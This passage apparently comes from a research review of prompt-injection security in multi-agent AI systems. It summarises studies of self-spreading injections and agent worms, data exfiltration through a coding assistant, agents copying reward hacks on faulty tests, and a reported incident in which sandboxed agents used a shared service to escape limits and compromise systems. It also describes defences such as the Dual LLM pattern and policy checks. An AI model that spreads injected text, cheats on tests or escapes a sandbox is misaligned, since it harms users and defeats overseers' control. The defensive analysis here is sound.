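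A bigger limitation for prompt injection is that written instructions compromised none of the 256 agents when the researchers tried them, either as text or as words inside an image. The rapid spread required an image optimised against the model, in a simulation whose rules made agents exchange and save pictures every round.

### Replications on the models of 2026

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested self-spreading ideas and goals on much newer models. In one experiment, six coding agents shared files and a task list and could message one another. The researchers gave one agent a system prompt, refined through an automated search, that promoted an ideology and instructed the agent to spread it. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end of the experiment.

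Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread on almost every model. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

The experiment also compared two layouts. In the first, the infected agent could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one, which could message the rest. Adoption was low in the second layout because the idea usually stalled at the second step. Most of the spread in the first layout therefore came from the original agent's messages, not from other agents adopting the idea and passing it on. The search had refined the prompts for the first layout, which may have exaggerated the difference.

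A second experiment allowed longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages at each meeting and then lost all record of the conversation, so an infection could survive only in files. Instructions for a specific act, such as deleting files or running an unknown installation script, spread at a fairly steady rate over many meetings. An agent that had saved the text in the file with its standing instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for an agent that had saved it elsewhere. At 55%, each infected agent would need to meet only two others for the infection to grow.

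A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to the text, and agents with the warning sometimes persuaded an infected partner to remove it. Agents with other work to do often didn't pass it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass it on even when the researchers had planted it in the model's instructions. On a simulated social network, where the text had to compete with unrelated posts, the search found no purely textual version that spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

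In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, on an isolated network. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. The infection travelled up to five steps, although it weakened as models reworded the text. Attacks succeeded most often, at 82%, when an infected agent recommended a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, which did not require the model to copy the text accurately. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes another worm, AgentHopper, which was shown to spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories.

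Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that an infection can outlast its source. A captured agent wrote the injected text into a configuration file that it loaded at every start, so the text remained after the conversation ended. But OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do on its host computer, stopped the attack completely without changing who could message whom. None of the public deployments the researchers examined had enabled the controls that could break the cycle of infection.

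### A group chat and a team of robots

Some attacks on groups of agents have not spread at all. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) put three agents in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. A fourth participant, which the agents treated as another agent, tried to extract it. The attempts mostly failed. In one case the agent revealed the secret, but the other two did not repeat it.

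This is weak evidence against the peer-to-peer view. The researchers ran each test only three to five times, on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The attack did not rely on self-replicating text, and the other two agents had instructions not to ask about the secret. Every agent in a group chat also sees every message, so the secret reached the whole group as soon as the first agent revealed it.

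Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, found that an injection could spread between robots putting food in a fridge in a simulated kitchen. They added hidden text to one robot's observations that told it to break a mug and an egg, as though the robot had read this on a notice. In a team of two, hidden text given to the first robot led the second to carry out harmful actions in all five runs, but text given to the second never affected the first. In a team of three, text given to the first robot affected each of the others in 60% of runs, and text given to the last affected neither of the others.

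However, a central program put all the robots' observations into one prompt and asked GPT-4o-mini to choose every robot's action, so the robots were not peers and did not message each other. The model read the first robot's observations before choosing an action for the second, which Nagaraja and colleagues think explains why the effect travelled in only one direction.

When each robot had a separate call to the model, as it would in a peer-to-peer system, spread to the second robot fell from 60% of runs to none. Only one of 12 reworded injections got past this defence. It spread through a memory that the robots still shared, and it worked in one run out of five. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of shared prompts and memories than of the danger of messages between peers.

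### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on agents with neighbours. The experiment studied agents that cheat on a programming task to pass an automated test, and it involved no injection. Each task included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade any workaround. In each network of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 honest ones. Every agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round.

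Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

This is imitation between agents, not prompt injection. No agent received hidden instructions to cheat or to pass anything on, and no outsider gained control of one. Vaid's result matters to the peer-to-peer view because it suggests that bad behaviour can spread along the same links as messages, and that a filter looking for hidden instructions would miss it.

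Some agents cheated without copying others. Only six agents in each network could see the planted agent's code at first, so most of the initial 11% must have had another cause. Vaid found in a separate test that agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. Cheating also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The networks all used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. In smaller tests with other models, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

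### Less authority, more contacts

A compromised peer starts with less authority than a compromised orchestrator. It has only its own tools, and Wang and Mannby's comparison suggests that other agents trust its reports less than they would a worker's.

On the peer-to-peer view, the number of contacts can make up for this. Suppose a compromised agent in a full mesh of 50 sends a malicious message to all the others, and each has a 10% chance of following it. After one round, about five more agents would be compromised, each with its own tools and 49 links. The initial harm would be smaller than from a compromised orchestrator, but it would grow with the number of links and the time before anyone noticed. That growth requires the newly compromised agents to pass the message on, a step that usually failed in Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding team.

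## The view that permissions matter more than the shape of the system

On the third view, developers should assume that an injection will capture some agent. The damage then depends on what that agent can read, change and send, and on which other agents will act on its requests. A single captured agent that can read customer records and send email could do a great deal of harm, while a hidden instruction that takes over every agent in a full mesh of 50 could do little if those agents can only read public web pages and write summaries for one another.

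*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) bases this view on ordinary computer security. An operating system checks each program's requests to open a file or use the network, rather than relying on the program to behave well. Similarly, the paper treats the model as untrusted and calls for software outside it to check every action an agent attempts against a written policy. The check should hold whether the model fell for an injection, made a mistake or was pursuing its own goal.

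The researchers analysed eleven published attacks on real products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and in at least six the agent had more access than it needed. In the Claude Code case, instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and leak them through a network command. Claude Code required the user's approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted that one. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the counts don't show how common each failure is.

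### Least privilege, and what an agent can get others to do

Under the principle of least privilege, each component has only the permissions its task requires. In the hiring example, the database agent might be allowed to read applicants' qualifications but not their home addresses, and the email agent might be allowed to send email only to company addresses. The tools or the surrounding software have to enforce these limits, because a captured agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its prompt.

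Splitting the tools between workers looks like least privilege, but OMNI-LEAK got round such a split because the orchestrator relayed a worker's request. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, compare this failure to one on Android phones, where an app with no permission to see the phone's location can obtain it through the settings app, which has that permission. An agent's real reach therefore includes what others will do for it:

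reach of an agent = its own permissions + the reach of every agent that will carry out its requests

If the orchestrator relays any request, a captured database agent can read the records and have them emailed to anyone, as though it held both tools. If the orchestrator only allows messages to the person the manager named, the captured agent can only influence what that one colleague reads. The topology is identical in both cases. Role-limited tools such as Paul and Nandy's restrict only the tools an agent holds itself, not what it can get other agents to do.

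The second term depends partly on the topology, because an agent can make requests only of agents it can reach. On this view, though, a link adds to the danger only if the agent at the other end will act on what it receives.

Working out which permissions a task requires is the difficult part. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent receives a new job in everyday language with each request and may discover what it needs only halfway through. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request, and acknowledge that usually nobody knows that set beforehand. A second model could write a policy for each request, but Christodorescu and colleagues object that nothing would guarantee the policy was right. They consider translating a request into a precise, verified policy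 an open research problem.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a simpler test for the risk of data theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three, but removing any one of them blocks the theft.

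Outside communication is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from the web or showing the user a link. A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where an attacker would see them.

In a group, the three powers may belong to different agents. The database agent has two, because its records are private and applicants wrote parts of them. The email agent has the third. A developer who checked each agent separately would find no trifecta, but the orchestrator connects all three powers whenever it passes a reply on, so the developer would have to check the routes that data can take through the whole system. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor on Google's Antigravity coding tool, in which a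 malicious web page led the main agent to collect the user's credentials. A browser subagent, a kind of worker, then provided the route for sending them out.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than data theft. Its model is a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, which, as Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains, allows code at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

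- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its developer could limit it to email from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it without private data, which removes B. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having the user approve each draft.

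In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta misses attacks that change things without stealing anything. But he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, when an agent with no private data can still do damage by acting on hostile text. Meta itself claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences.

How the rule applies to a group of agents depends on what counts as a session. Meta describes a new session as one that starts with a fresh context window, so the model's input contains no earlier text. Workers often start each subtask that way, so a developer could comply with the rule as written while the orchestrator passed hostile text from one worker to the next. The email agent has only C when considered alone, but the summary it sends comes from private records that strangers helped to write, so in practice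 it has A and B too. The rule protects a group only if the developer counts the properties of the data as well as those of the agent handling it.

On that reading, the hiring system breaks the rule and needs a restriction, such as requiring the manager to approve each email. Meta also permits an agent to make a one-way switch during a session: it browses the web first, then loses the ability to communicate outside the company before it opens internal systems. This doesn't work if the manager wants the summary sent outside the company.

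User approval can also fail. Willison (2023) predicted in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Meta warns of users who confirm without reading.

### The Dual LLM pattern on the hiring system

The Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in that 2023 article, uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted content. The planning model, called the privileged model, sees the user's request and can ask for tools to run. The reading model, called the quarantined model, has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software that sits between them, runs the tools and stores untrusted text under placeholder names, so the privileged model can decide where a piece of text should go without reading it.

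In the hiring system, the orchestrator would be the privileged model and a worker with no tools would be the quarantined one. The controller would run the database and email tools. The table traces the manager's request to send a summary to a colleague.

| Step | Component | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privileged model | The manager's request | Asks for the applicants' records |
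| 2 | Controller | The records | Stores them as RECORDS and reports that they are ready |
| 3 | Privileged model | The name RECORDS | Asks for a summary of RECORDS |
| 4 | Quarantined model | The full text of the records, including anything hidden there | Writes the summary |
| 5 | Controller | The summary | Stores it as SUMMARY and reports that it is ready |
| 6 | Privileged model | The name SUMMARY, and the address in the manager's request | Asks for SUMMARY to go to that address |
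| 7 | Controller | The summary and the address | Puts the text into the email and sends it |

Text hidden in a record can still fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot send email. It also cannot pass a request to the orchestrator, which the database agent did in OMNI-LEAK, because the orchestrator receives only the word SUMMARY. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "qualified" or "not qualified". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and show it to the privileged model.

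A dishonest applicant could still tamper with the summary by having the quarantined model praise them, leave out a rival or include another applicant's private details. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) adds that text drafted this way could carry a new injection to the user's coworkers, whose own assistants may read it. If the recipient's address came from a record instead of the manager's request, the attacker could also choose who received the email. A later system, CaMeL, checks where data is going at each step, and Willison credits it with fixing a flaw in his pattern.

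Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A user can also undo it by pasting in a stranger's text, which the privileged model will treat as the user's own.

### Six patterns and where they fit

The Dual LLM pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a harmful action. The last column of the table shows how the patterns apply to orchestrators, workers and peers.

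| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it costs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results cannot influence the model | The developer must foresee every action, and the model cannot react to what happens | An orchestrator that only routes requests, or a peer that accepts a short list of them |
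| Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside data | Outside data cannot add an action | The model cannot change course because of what it finds | An orchestrator |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | A malicious document affects only its own answer | The task must divide into separate documents | Workers that read many files |
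| Dual LLM | The planning model never reads untrusted text | The planning model cannot reason about the content | An orchestrator paired with a worker that has no tools |
| Code-then-execute: the model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Outside data cannot change the program | The program must provide for every case in advance | An orchestrator |
| Context minimisation: the system deletes text from the model's input once it has served its purpose | Deleted text cannot directly influence later steps | The reply cannot reflect details that the system deleted | A worker or a peer that answers requests |

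Under plan-then-execute, a form of control-flow integrity, untrusted content cannot add actions to the plan made from the user's request. For the manager's request, the plan would be to read the records, summarise them and email the named colleague. Hidden text could alter the summary but could not add a second email. The protection is weaker when the planned tools are broad. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant's plan contains only searching for files and moving them, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive. A fixed plan therefore works best alongside least privilege.

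They expect a fixed plan to limit an email assistant only a little, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. A fixed plan is more restrictive for an agent that answers questions from a database. Such an agent often needs to check whether its first results answer the question, and a fixed plan rules that out.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the request itself. In one example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's words and writes its reply from the query's results alone. A worker could treat its orchestrator's messages the same way, which would limit boundary laundering. The query can still contain an injection, though. In a medical example, the researchers found that even a model's summary of a patient's symptoms might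 contain one, so they suggest a form with no free text.

Map-reduce suits the hiring system. A separate model scores each CV against fixed criteria, and ordinary software ranks the scores. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV can raise their own score but cannot lower anyone else's.

Peers are harder to protect, because several of the patterns rely on a planner that sees only the user's request. In a peer-to-peer system, an agent's instructions may come from another agent that has read untrusted text. A peer can still accept only a fixed list of requests and reply only in a fixed format, but it then loses much of the free conversation that makes peers useful to each other.

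The coding agent shows how much security restrictions can limit what an agent can do. In the safest version, it sees outside code only as a formal list of functions, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters, and never sees the documentation or examples that a programmer would normally read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with today's kind of language model, and recommend building agents for specific applications. Their evidence is ten case studies worked through on paper, without attack experiments.

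### Treating the worker as already hostile

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) propose a design for AI systems that test the security of other computers. Their "worker" is the isolated environment, usually a container, where commands run, and it has no model of its own. The "orchestrator" is the software that runs the model and issues the commands. Pasquini and colleagues assume that an attacker will eventually control the worker completely, and they design the rest of the system so that the attacker gets no further.

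The worker holds no passwords or keys. Tools that need a key go through the orchestrator, which holds the keys. The two sides have separate networks and no shared folders, and they communicate through just two channels. One carries commands to the worker and results back. The other delivers files to an isolated directory, where software or a person can inspect them. The orchestrator treats everything it receives as potentially malicious. It also runs as few tools as possible itself, because those tools would run close to the secrets.

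All the worker's network traffic passes through a proxy that blocks unapproved destinations, and neither the worker nor the model can edit the list of approved destinations. A few tools, such as port scanners, need extra operating-system privileges. Each runs in its own container and accepts only a narrow set of requests, so the model cannot run arbitrary code there. Pasquini and colleagues see little benefit in restricting individual commands in the ordinary worker, because that worker is disposable and contains nothing worth stealing.

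They leave two problems open. An attacker who controls the worker can still misuse it against any destination the proxy allows. Hostile text can also survive in the system's memory and influence later jobs. A person could approve rare events, such as the creation of a new skill, but memory changes too often for a person to approve each change, so they advise sharing as little memory as possible between jobs.

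The design protects the orchestrator's computer better than it protects the orchestrator's decisions. A hostile worker can still return a false report, and separating networks and folders would not stop the orchestrator in OMNI-LEAK from ordering the email to be sent. *AgentKernel* (2026) therefore treats both the orchestration layer and the agents as untrusted.

### SEAgent, access control outside the model

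Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to catch orders like that one. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent records every message, tool call and document lookup in a graph. Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks the path that led to the call against a set of policies, and can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

The policies depend on labels that developers attach to tools, agents and databases. A web search might be labelled as returning unfiltered outside content, and unlocking a door as highly sensitive. One policy blocks any sensitive change if unfiltered outside content appears earlier on the path. The path can run through several agents, so hostile text can still be traced to its source after a well-behaved agent passes it on. In one case study, a browser agent with a malicious system prompt asked a smart-lock agent to open a door. SEAgent stopped the call because the path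 included an unverified agent.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% of the time against the earlier isolation system IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on InjecAgent, another benchmark for single agents. These included attacks through retrieved documents, which succeeded up to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent.

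Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly blocked two legitimate tasks. Both used three or more tools, and they made up about 5% of the tasks in that group. In a second test, which included SEAgent's memory component, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68%. The drop was concentrated in tasks with two tools, where the share fell from 74% to 50%.

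There is less evidence for groups of agents. Ji and colleagues relied on case studies for attacks that pass from one agent to another. They tested usefulness with several agents, but with the policies switched off, because the tools in that benchmark were simulations without labels. The results therefore don't show how often SEAgent would interrupt legitimate cooperation between agents. SEAgent also allows any action that no policy covers, so its protection depends on whether the developer foresaw the attack and labelled the tools correctly.

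Another SEAgent policy blocks every path from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool. If a developer labeled the applicants' records highly sensitive, the policy would stop both the theft and the manager's legitimate request. Ji and colleagues suggest that developers can refine the rules, for example by checking whether the recipient's address belongs to a trusted domain.

### When the job requires the forbidden combination

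The main objection to this view is that useful agents often need the powers that permission rules keep apart. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores all outside claims will refuse the refund even when the approval is real. The email contains no hidden command for a filter to find, only a statement that may or may not be true.

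They develop this into an informal argument that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some honest requests. Any action a rule forbids could be right in some circumstances. An attacker can claim that those circumstances exist, and an agent with no independent evidence cannot tell whether the claim is true. The argument is persuasive, but it leaves open how many honest requests a good policy would have to block. If the rate were low, such as one wrongly delayed refund in a thousand, a company might accept it.

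Some claims are also easy to check. The refund agent could look up the approval in the company's own records and ignore what the email says. Christodorescu and colleagues describe "endorsement", in which a policy treats specific outside data as trusted for one defined purpose. For example, an agent might follow documentation that a known supplier has signed. They caution that a signature proves only where the document came from, and that deciding when to allow such exceptions is a longstanding problem. Where no check is possible, the defender can still limit the loss, so that a false approval might cost the company one refund without exposing the payroll.

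Commercial agents are asking for permission less often. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several paid plans. In that mode, a model assesses the agent's actions, so part of the protection again depends on a model's judgement.

Another objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and get around limits on their internet access. Without direction from an outside attacker, they then compromised Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the boundary was badly built, because the service would make unauthorised requests for the agents and let them write where others could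 read. They concede that it is difficult to build a boundary without such gaps.

The incident also weakens the contrast between permissions and topology. The sandboxes were meant to keep the agents apart, so by design there were no links between them, but permission to write to a shared service created one.

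## Does an orchestrator stop an injection or pass it on?

The first two views disagree about what an orchestrator does with hostile text. According to one, it passes the text on with its own authority, as it did in OMNI-LEAK. According to the other, it is the natural place to stop an attack that would otherwise spread from agent to agent, as Prompt Infection did. To compare these views, researchers need to run the same attack on similar agents with and without an orchestrator. Several research groups have done this, and their results conflict.

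### Hidden instructions aimed at a privileged agent

Liang and colleagues arranged three agent frameworks, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL, in each of five topologies. A user asked the system to summarise a web page or explain a code repository, and the attacker had planted text in that material. The attacker was targeting a different agent, which could change files and run commands but took messages only from other agents. In half the tests the attacker wanted a harmless diversion, such as an irrelevant diagnostic command, and in the other half real damage, such as deleting files. The researchers ran each of 180 configurations 50 times.

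The table averages the success rates over frameworks, models and aims. In the full attack, the attacker has worked out how the agents are connected and uses the researchers' model of how influence spreads to choose a route to the target. In the next column, the attacker knows the connections but takes the shortest route. In the last column, which covers only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the attacker does not know the connections.

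| Topology | Full attack | Shortest route | Connections unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 64% | 46% | 14% |
| Tree | 61% | 61% | 15% |
| Ring | 57% | 57% | 12% |
| Chain | 54% | 54% | 11% |
| Mesh | 51% | 25% | 10% |

Liang and colleagues think the star and tree did worst because hubs pass instructions on mostly intact, whereas a chain or mesh gives more agents a chance to reword or drop them. The agent that first read the planted text followed it in about 76% of attempts. If that rate was the same in every topology, an agent that followed the text went on to cause the intended action about 85% of the time in a star and 68% in a mesh.

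The shortest-route results weaken this explanation, because the star drops from first place to fourth. A true star has only one route between any two outer agents, so the choice of route could not matter. The star in this study evidently had extra links, so it is an imperfect test of a system where everything passes through one hub. The model also mattered slightly more than the topology. Average success was 50% with GPT-4o, 57% with DeepSeek-R1 and 66% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now outdated models.

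Two older attacks, Crescendo and Pop-up, succeeded 37% to 77% of the time against single agents and never against the three multi-agent frameworks. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a click on a malicious pop-up could count as success against a single agent, while the multi-agent tests required a harmful action such as deleting a file. In LangManus, Pop-up took over the browsing agent, but its instruction never reached the agent that could delete files, so the attack's failure is not evidence that an orchestrator recognised it.

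Liang and colleagues also attacked local copies of two public applications, GPT-Researcher and TradingAgents, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%). This rate is not comparable with those in the table because they allowed up to ten revisions of the attack per scenario. In one of the failed scenarios, the attacker's only way in was a feed of price data, and the system's formatting left little free text for an agent to follow.

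### An orchestrator that halved the success rate

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with hidden instructions in *TAMAS*. They built four-agent systems for education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and ran them on ten models. The agents also had access to a harmful tool, and the attacker tried to get one of them to use it.

Three of the arrangements, Magentic-One, Round-Robin and Swarm, came from AutoGen. Magentic-One has an orchestrator, and Round-Robin does not. In Swarm, each agent chooses which agent goes next, and all the agents see the same messages. The table gives average success rates across the ten models, with 50 cases per model in each cell.

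| Arrangement | Instruction in a tool's output | Instruction in the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 27% | 82% |
| Round-Robin | 56% | 79% |
| Swarm | 52% | 68% |

The orchestrator helped only when the injected instruction arrived in a tool's output. When the attacker added it to the user's request, Magentic-One did worst. This would make sense if the orchestrator plans from the user's request and gives less weight to what comes back later.

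There is little sign that the orchestrator detected the hidden instructions. Agents in all three arrangements refused them in fewer than 4% of cases. The arrangements differed in how often agents tried to follow the instructions and failed, which happened in 69% of cases in Magentic-One and 40% in Round-Robin. However, a language model sorted the results, and it had no category for instructions that the agents ignored, so some of these failed "attempts" may be instructions that the orchestrator left out of its plan.

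For OpenAI's three models, incompetence is unlikely to explain why Magentic-One was harder to hijack than Round-Robin. The models completed an average of 75% of harmless tasks in Magentic-One, compared with 42% in Round-Robin.

In CrewAI, the other framework tested, an orchestrator made almost no difference. The average safety score across all six types of attack was 37.1 out of 100 with an orchestrator and 36.0 with agents working in sequence. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised both averages with unusually high scores of 77 and 91. Kavathekar and colleagues say CrewAI generally scores higher because it assigns tasks to agents in advance. If they are right, assigning tasks this way gives some protection with or without an orchestrator.

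### False news in a trading system

The attacker in the next study gives no instructions at all. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, assume someone who can only post false news in public, where an agent that trades shares will read it as evidence. They compared a single agent with three multi-agent arrangements, all running on GPT-4o-mini:

- In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader.
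- In the star, three analysts with different specialisms report to an aggregator, which reports to a trader.
- In the debate, three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and a trader reads the whole discussion.

An attack counted as successful if the decision to buy, sell or hold differed from the one the single agent made without the false news. The researchers tested eight shares and repeated each test five times, for 200 runs per arrangement.

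| False content | One agent | Chain | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Slanted opinion | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selective evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Fake market indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several sources that agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

The false story still appeared in an intermediate agent's messages in every run, even in the star, so a test that checked only whether it had spread would have missed the difference in the trader's response. In the star, the aggregator compared the analysts' assessments with one another and with real market indicators, then wrote a cautious summary, and the trader usually declined to act on the story. In the debate, the analysts' exchanges made the story look like a consensus.

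This is strong evidence for having an aggregator, but an aggregator differs from an orchestrator because it assigns no work and sends nothing back to the analysts, so it cannot pass a false story on to other workers. Not all of the benefit depends on the star, either. The chain has only one analyst and one reviewer, yet it reduced average attack success from 75% to 28% and did as well as the star against invented events. The star's main advantage was against evidence that seemed to come from several sources.

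The test also favours caution, because the decision without false news was to hold for seven of the eight shares. A system that did nothing whenever the news was alarming would have scored well. Wang and Saxena checked for this by comparing each arrangement with its own decisions on ordinary news. The attack's average success rate was then 10% for the star, 31% for the chain and 84% for the debate. The star also matched the single agent's decision on all eight shares when the news was ordinary. That rules out a large general reluctance to trade, but it doesn't show that the star would act on a true report as dramatic as the invented ones.

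### A hub that spreads wrong answers and can stop them

In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a star in which the centre does send messages back out. Three agents in each system were hostile from the start, and the agents exchanged answers for three rounds. In one test using GPT-4o-mini and common-sense questions, the attack success rate in the star rose from 33% after the first round to 50% after the third. It rose from 31% to 42% in a chain and from 29% to 33% in a tree.

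They explain that when a hostile outer agent sends the centre a misleading message, the centre passes it to everyone else. But the star's disadvantage was small overall. Across six tests without a defence, average attack success after three rounds was 33% in the star, 31% in the chain and in a randomly connected network, and 27% in the tree.

The BlindGuard defence flags the three most suspicious agents and cuts their outgoing links. In one example, it wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre of a star. Cutting that agent's links still stopped the attack, because the outer agents had no other way to reach one another. The central agent was both the most effective spreader of wrong answers and the best place to stop them. On the common-sense questions, the defence reduced the attack's success rate in the star from 50% to 22%, the largest fall in any of the four topologies.

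Isolating the central agent does little harm when every agent can answer the question alone. In the hiring system, isolating the orchestrator would stop all work, because it could no longer send instructions to the other agents.

### Why a second source helps

Research on unreliable agents helps explain why some hubs filter bad information. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced errors into one agent at a time in six published systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat systems and 23.7% in chains. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to the agent at the top, which receives several answers to the same subtask and can discard a bad one.

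The faulty agent was always a lower one, such as one of two debaters, and never the judge above them. The results therefore don't measure how much damage a faulty top agent would cause. The comparison was also uneven, because the faulty agent in the chains did the main work and no other agent had the same job.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports a different ranking for faults in the messages between agents. Its flat system completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for a chain and 3.2% for a hierarchy. The flat system had an extra link that carried the evidence directly to the agents that needed it, whereas the chain and the hierarchy lost their only copy. The large advantage appeared only when the extra link already carried the necessary information. The flat system's remaining failures were harder to notice, as 52% were silent, compared with about 18% in the other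 two.

These rankings conflict only if a system's shape determines its reliability. In both studies, the most reliable system was the one where an agent could draw on a second copy of the information or a second attempt at the work. An orchestrator usually lacks this, because it gives each worker a different part of the task. In OMNI-LEAK, only one worker had read the database, so the orchestrator had no other report to compare with that worker's reply.

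### Malicious users and divided tasks

Hagag and colleagues tested openly harmful requests from users, not injections. In their star system, an orchestrator divides the request among four specialists, each with only some of the tools. The chain and mesh systems have four specialists and no orchestrator. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each system completed.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o, browser | GPT-4o, coding | GPT-4o, desktop | GPT-5.4, browser | GPT-5.4, coding | GPT-5.4, desktop |
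|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 11.4% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 3% | 0% | 6.8% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 1.2% | 11.4% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 6.8% |

With GPT-4o, the star was the most dangerous of the three topologies for browser tasks and the least dangerous for coding. Hagag and colleagues think the difference depends on how much of the request each agent sees. A browser specialist in the star receives single steps, such as a box to fill in, that look harmless on their own, while each agent in the mesh sees the whole goal and can refuse it. The coding chain runs from design to code to review to test, so a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time later agents read it. The chain refused 8% of the harmful coding tasks at the planning stage, compared with 26% for the star and 33% for the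 mesh.

Poor browser skill does not seem to explain why the mesh completed few harmful browser tasks. At first it completed only 81% of honest tasks, compared with 98% for the star. When the researchers gave its agents a shared record of everything that had happened, it completed 98% of honest tasks and still only 8% of harmful ones.

In browser tasks, the added danger came from dividing the work between specialists, not from the orchestrator itself. An orchestrator with a single worker completed 5% of the harmful tasks, half the rate of an agent working alone. With two specialists, the rate rose to 38%, because dividing the work hid the purpose of the request from the agents that carried it out.

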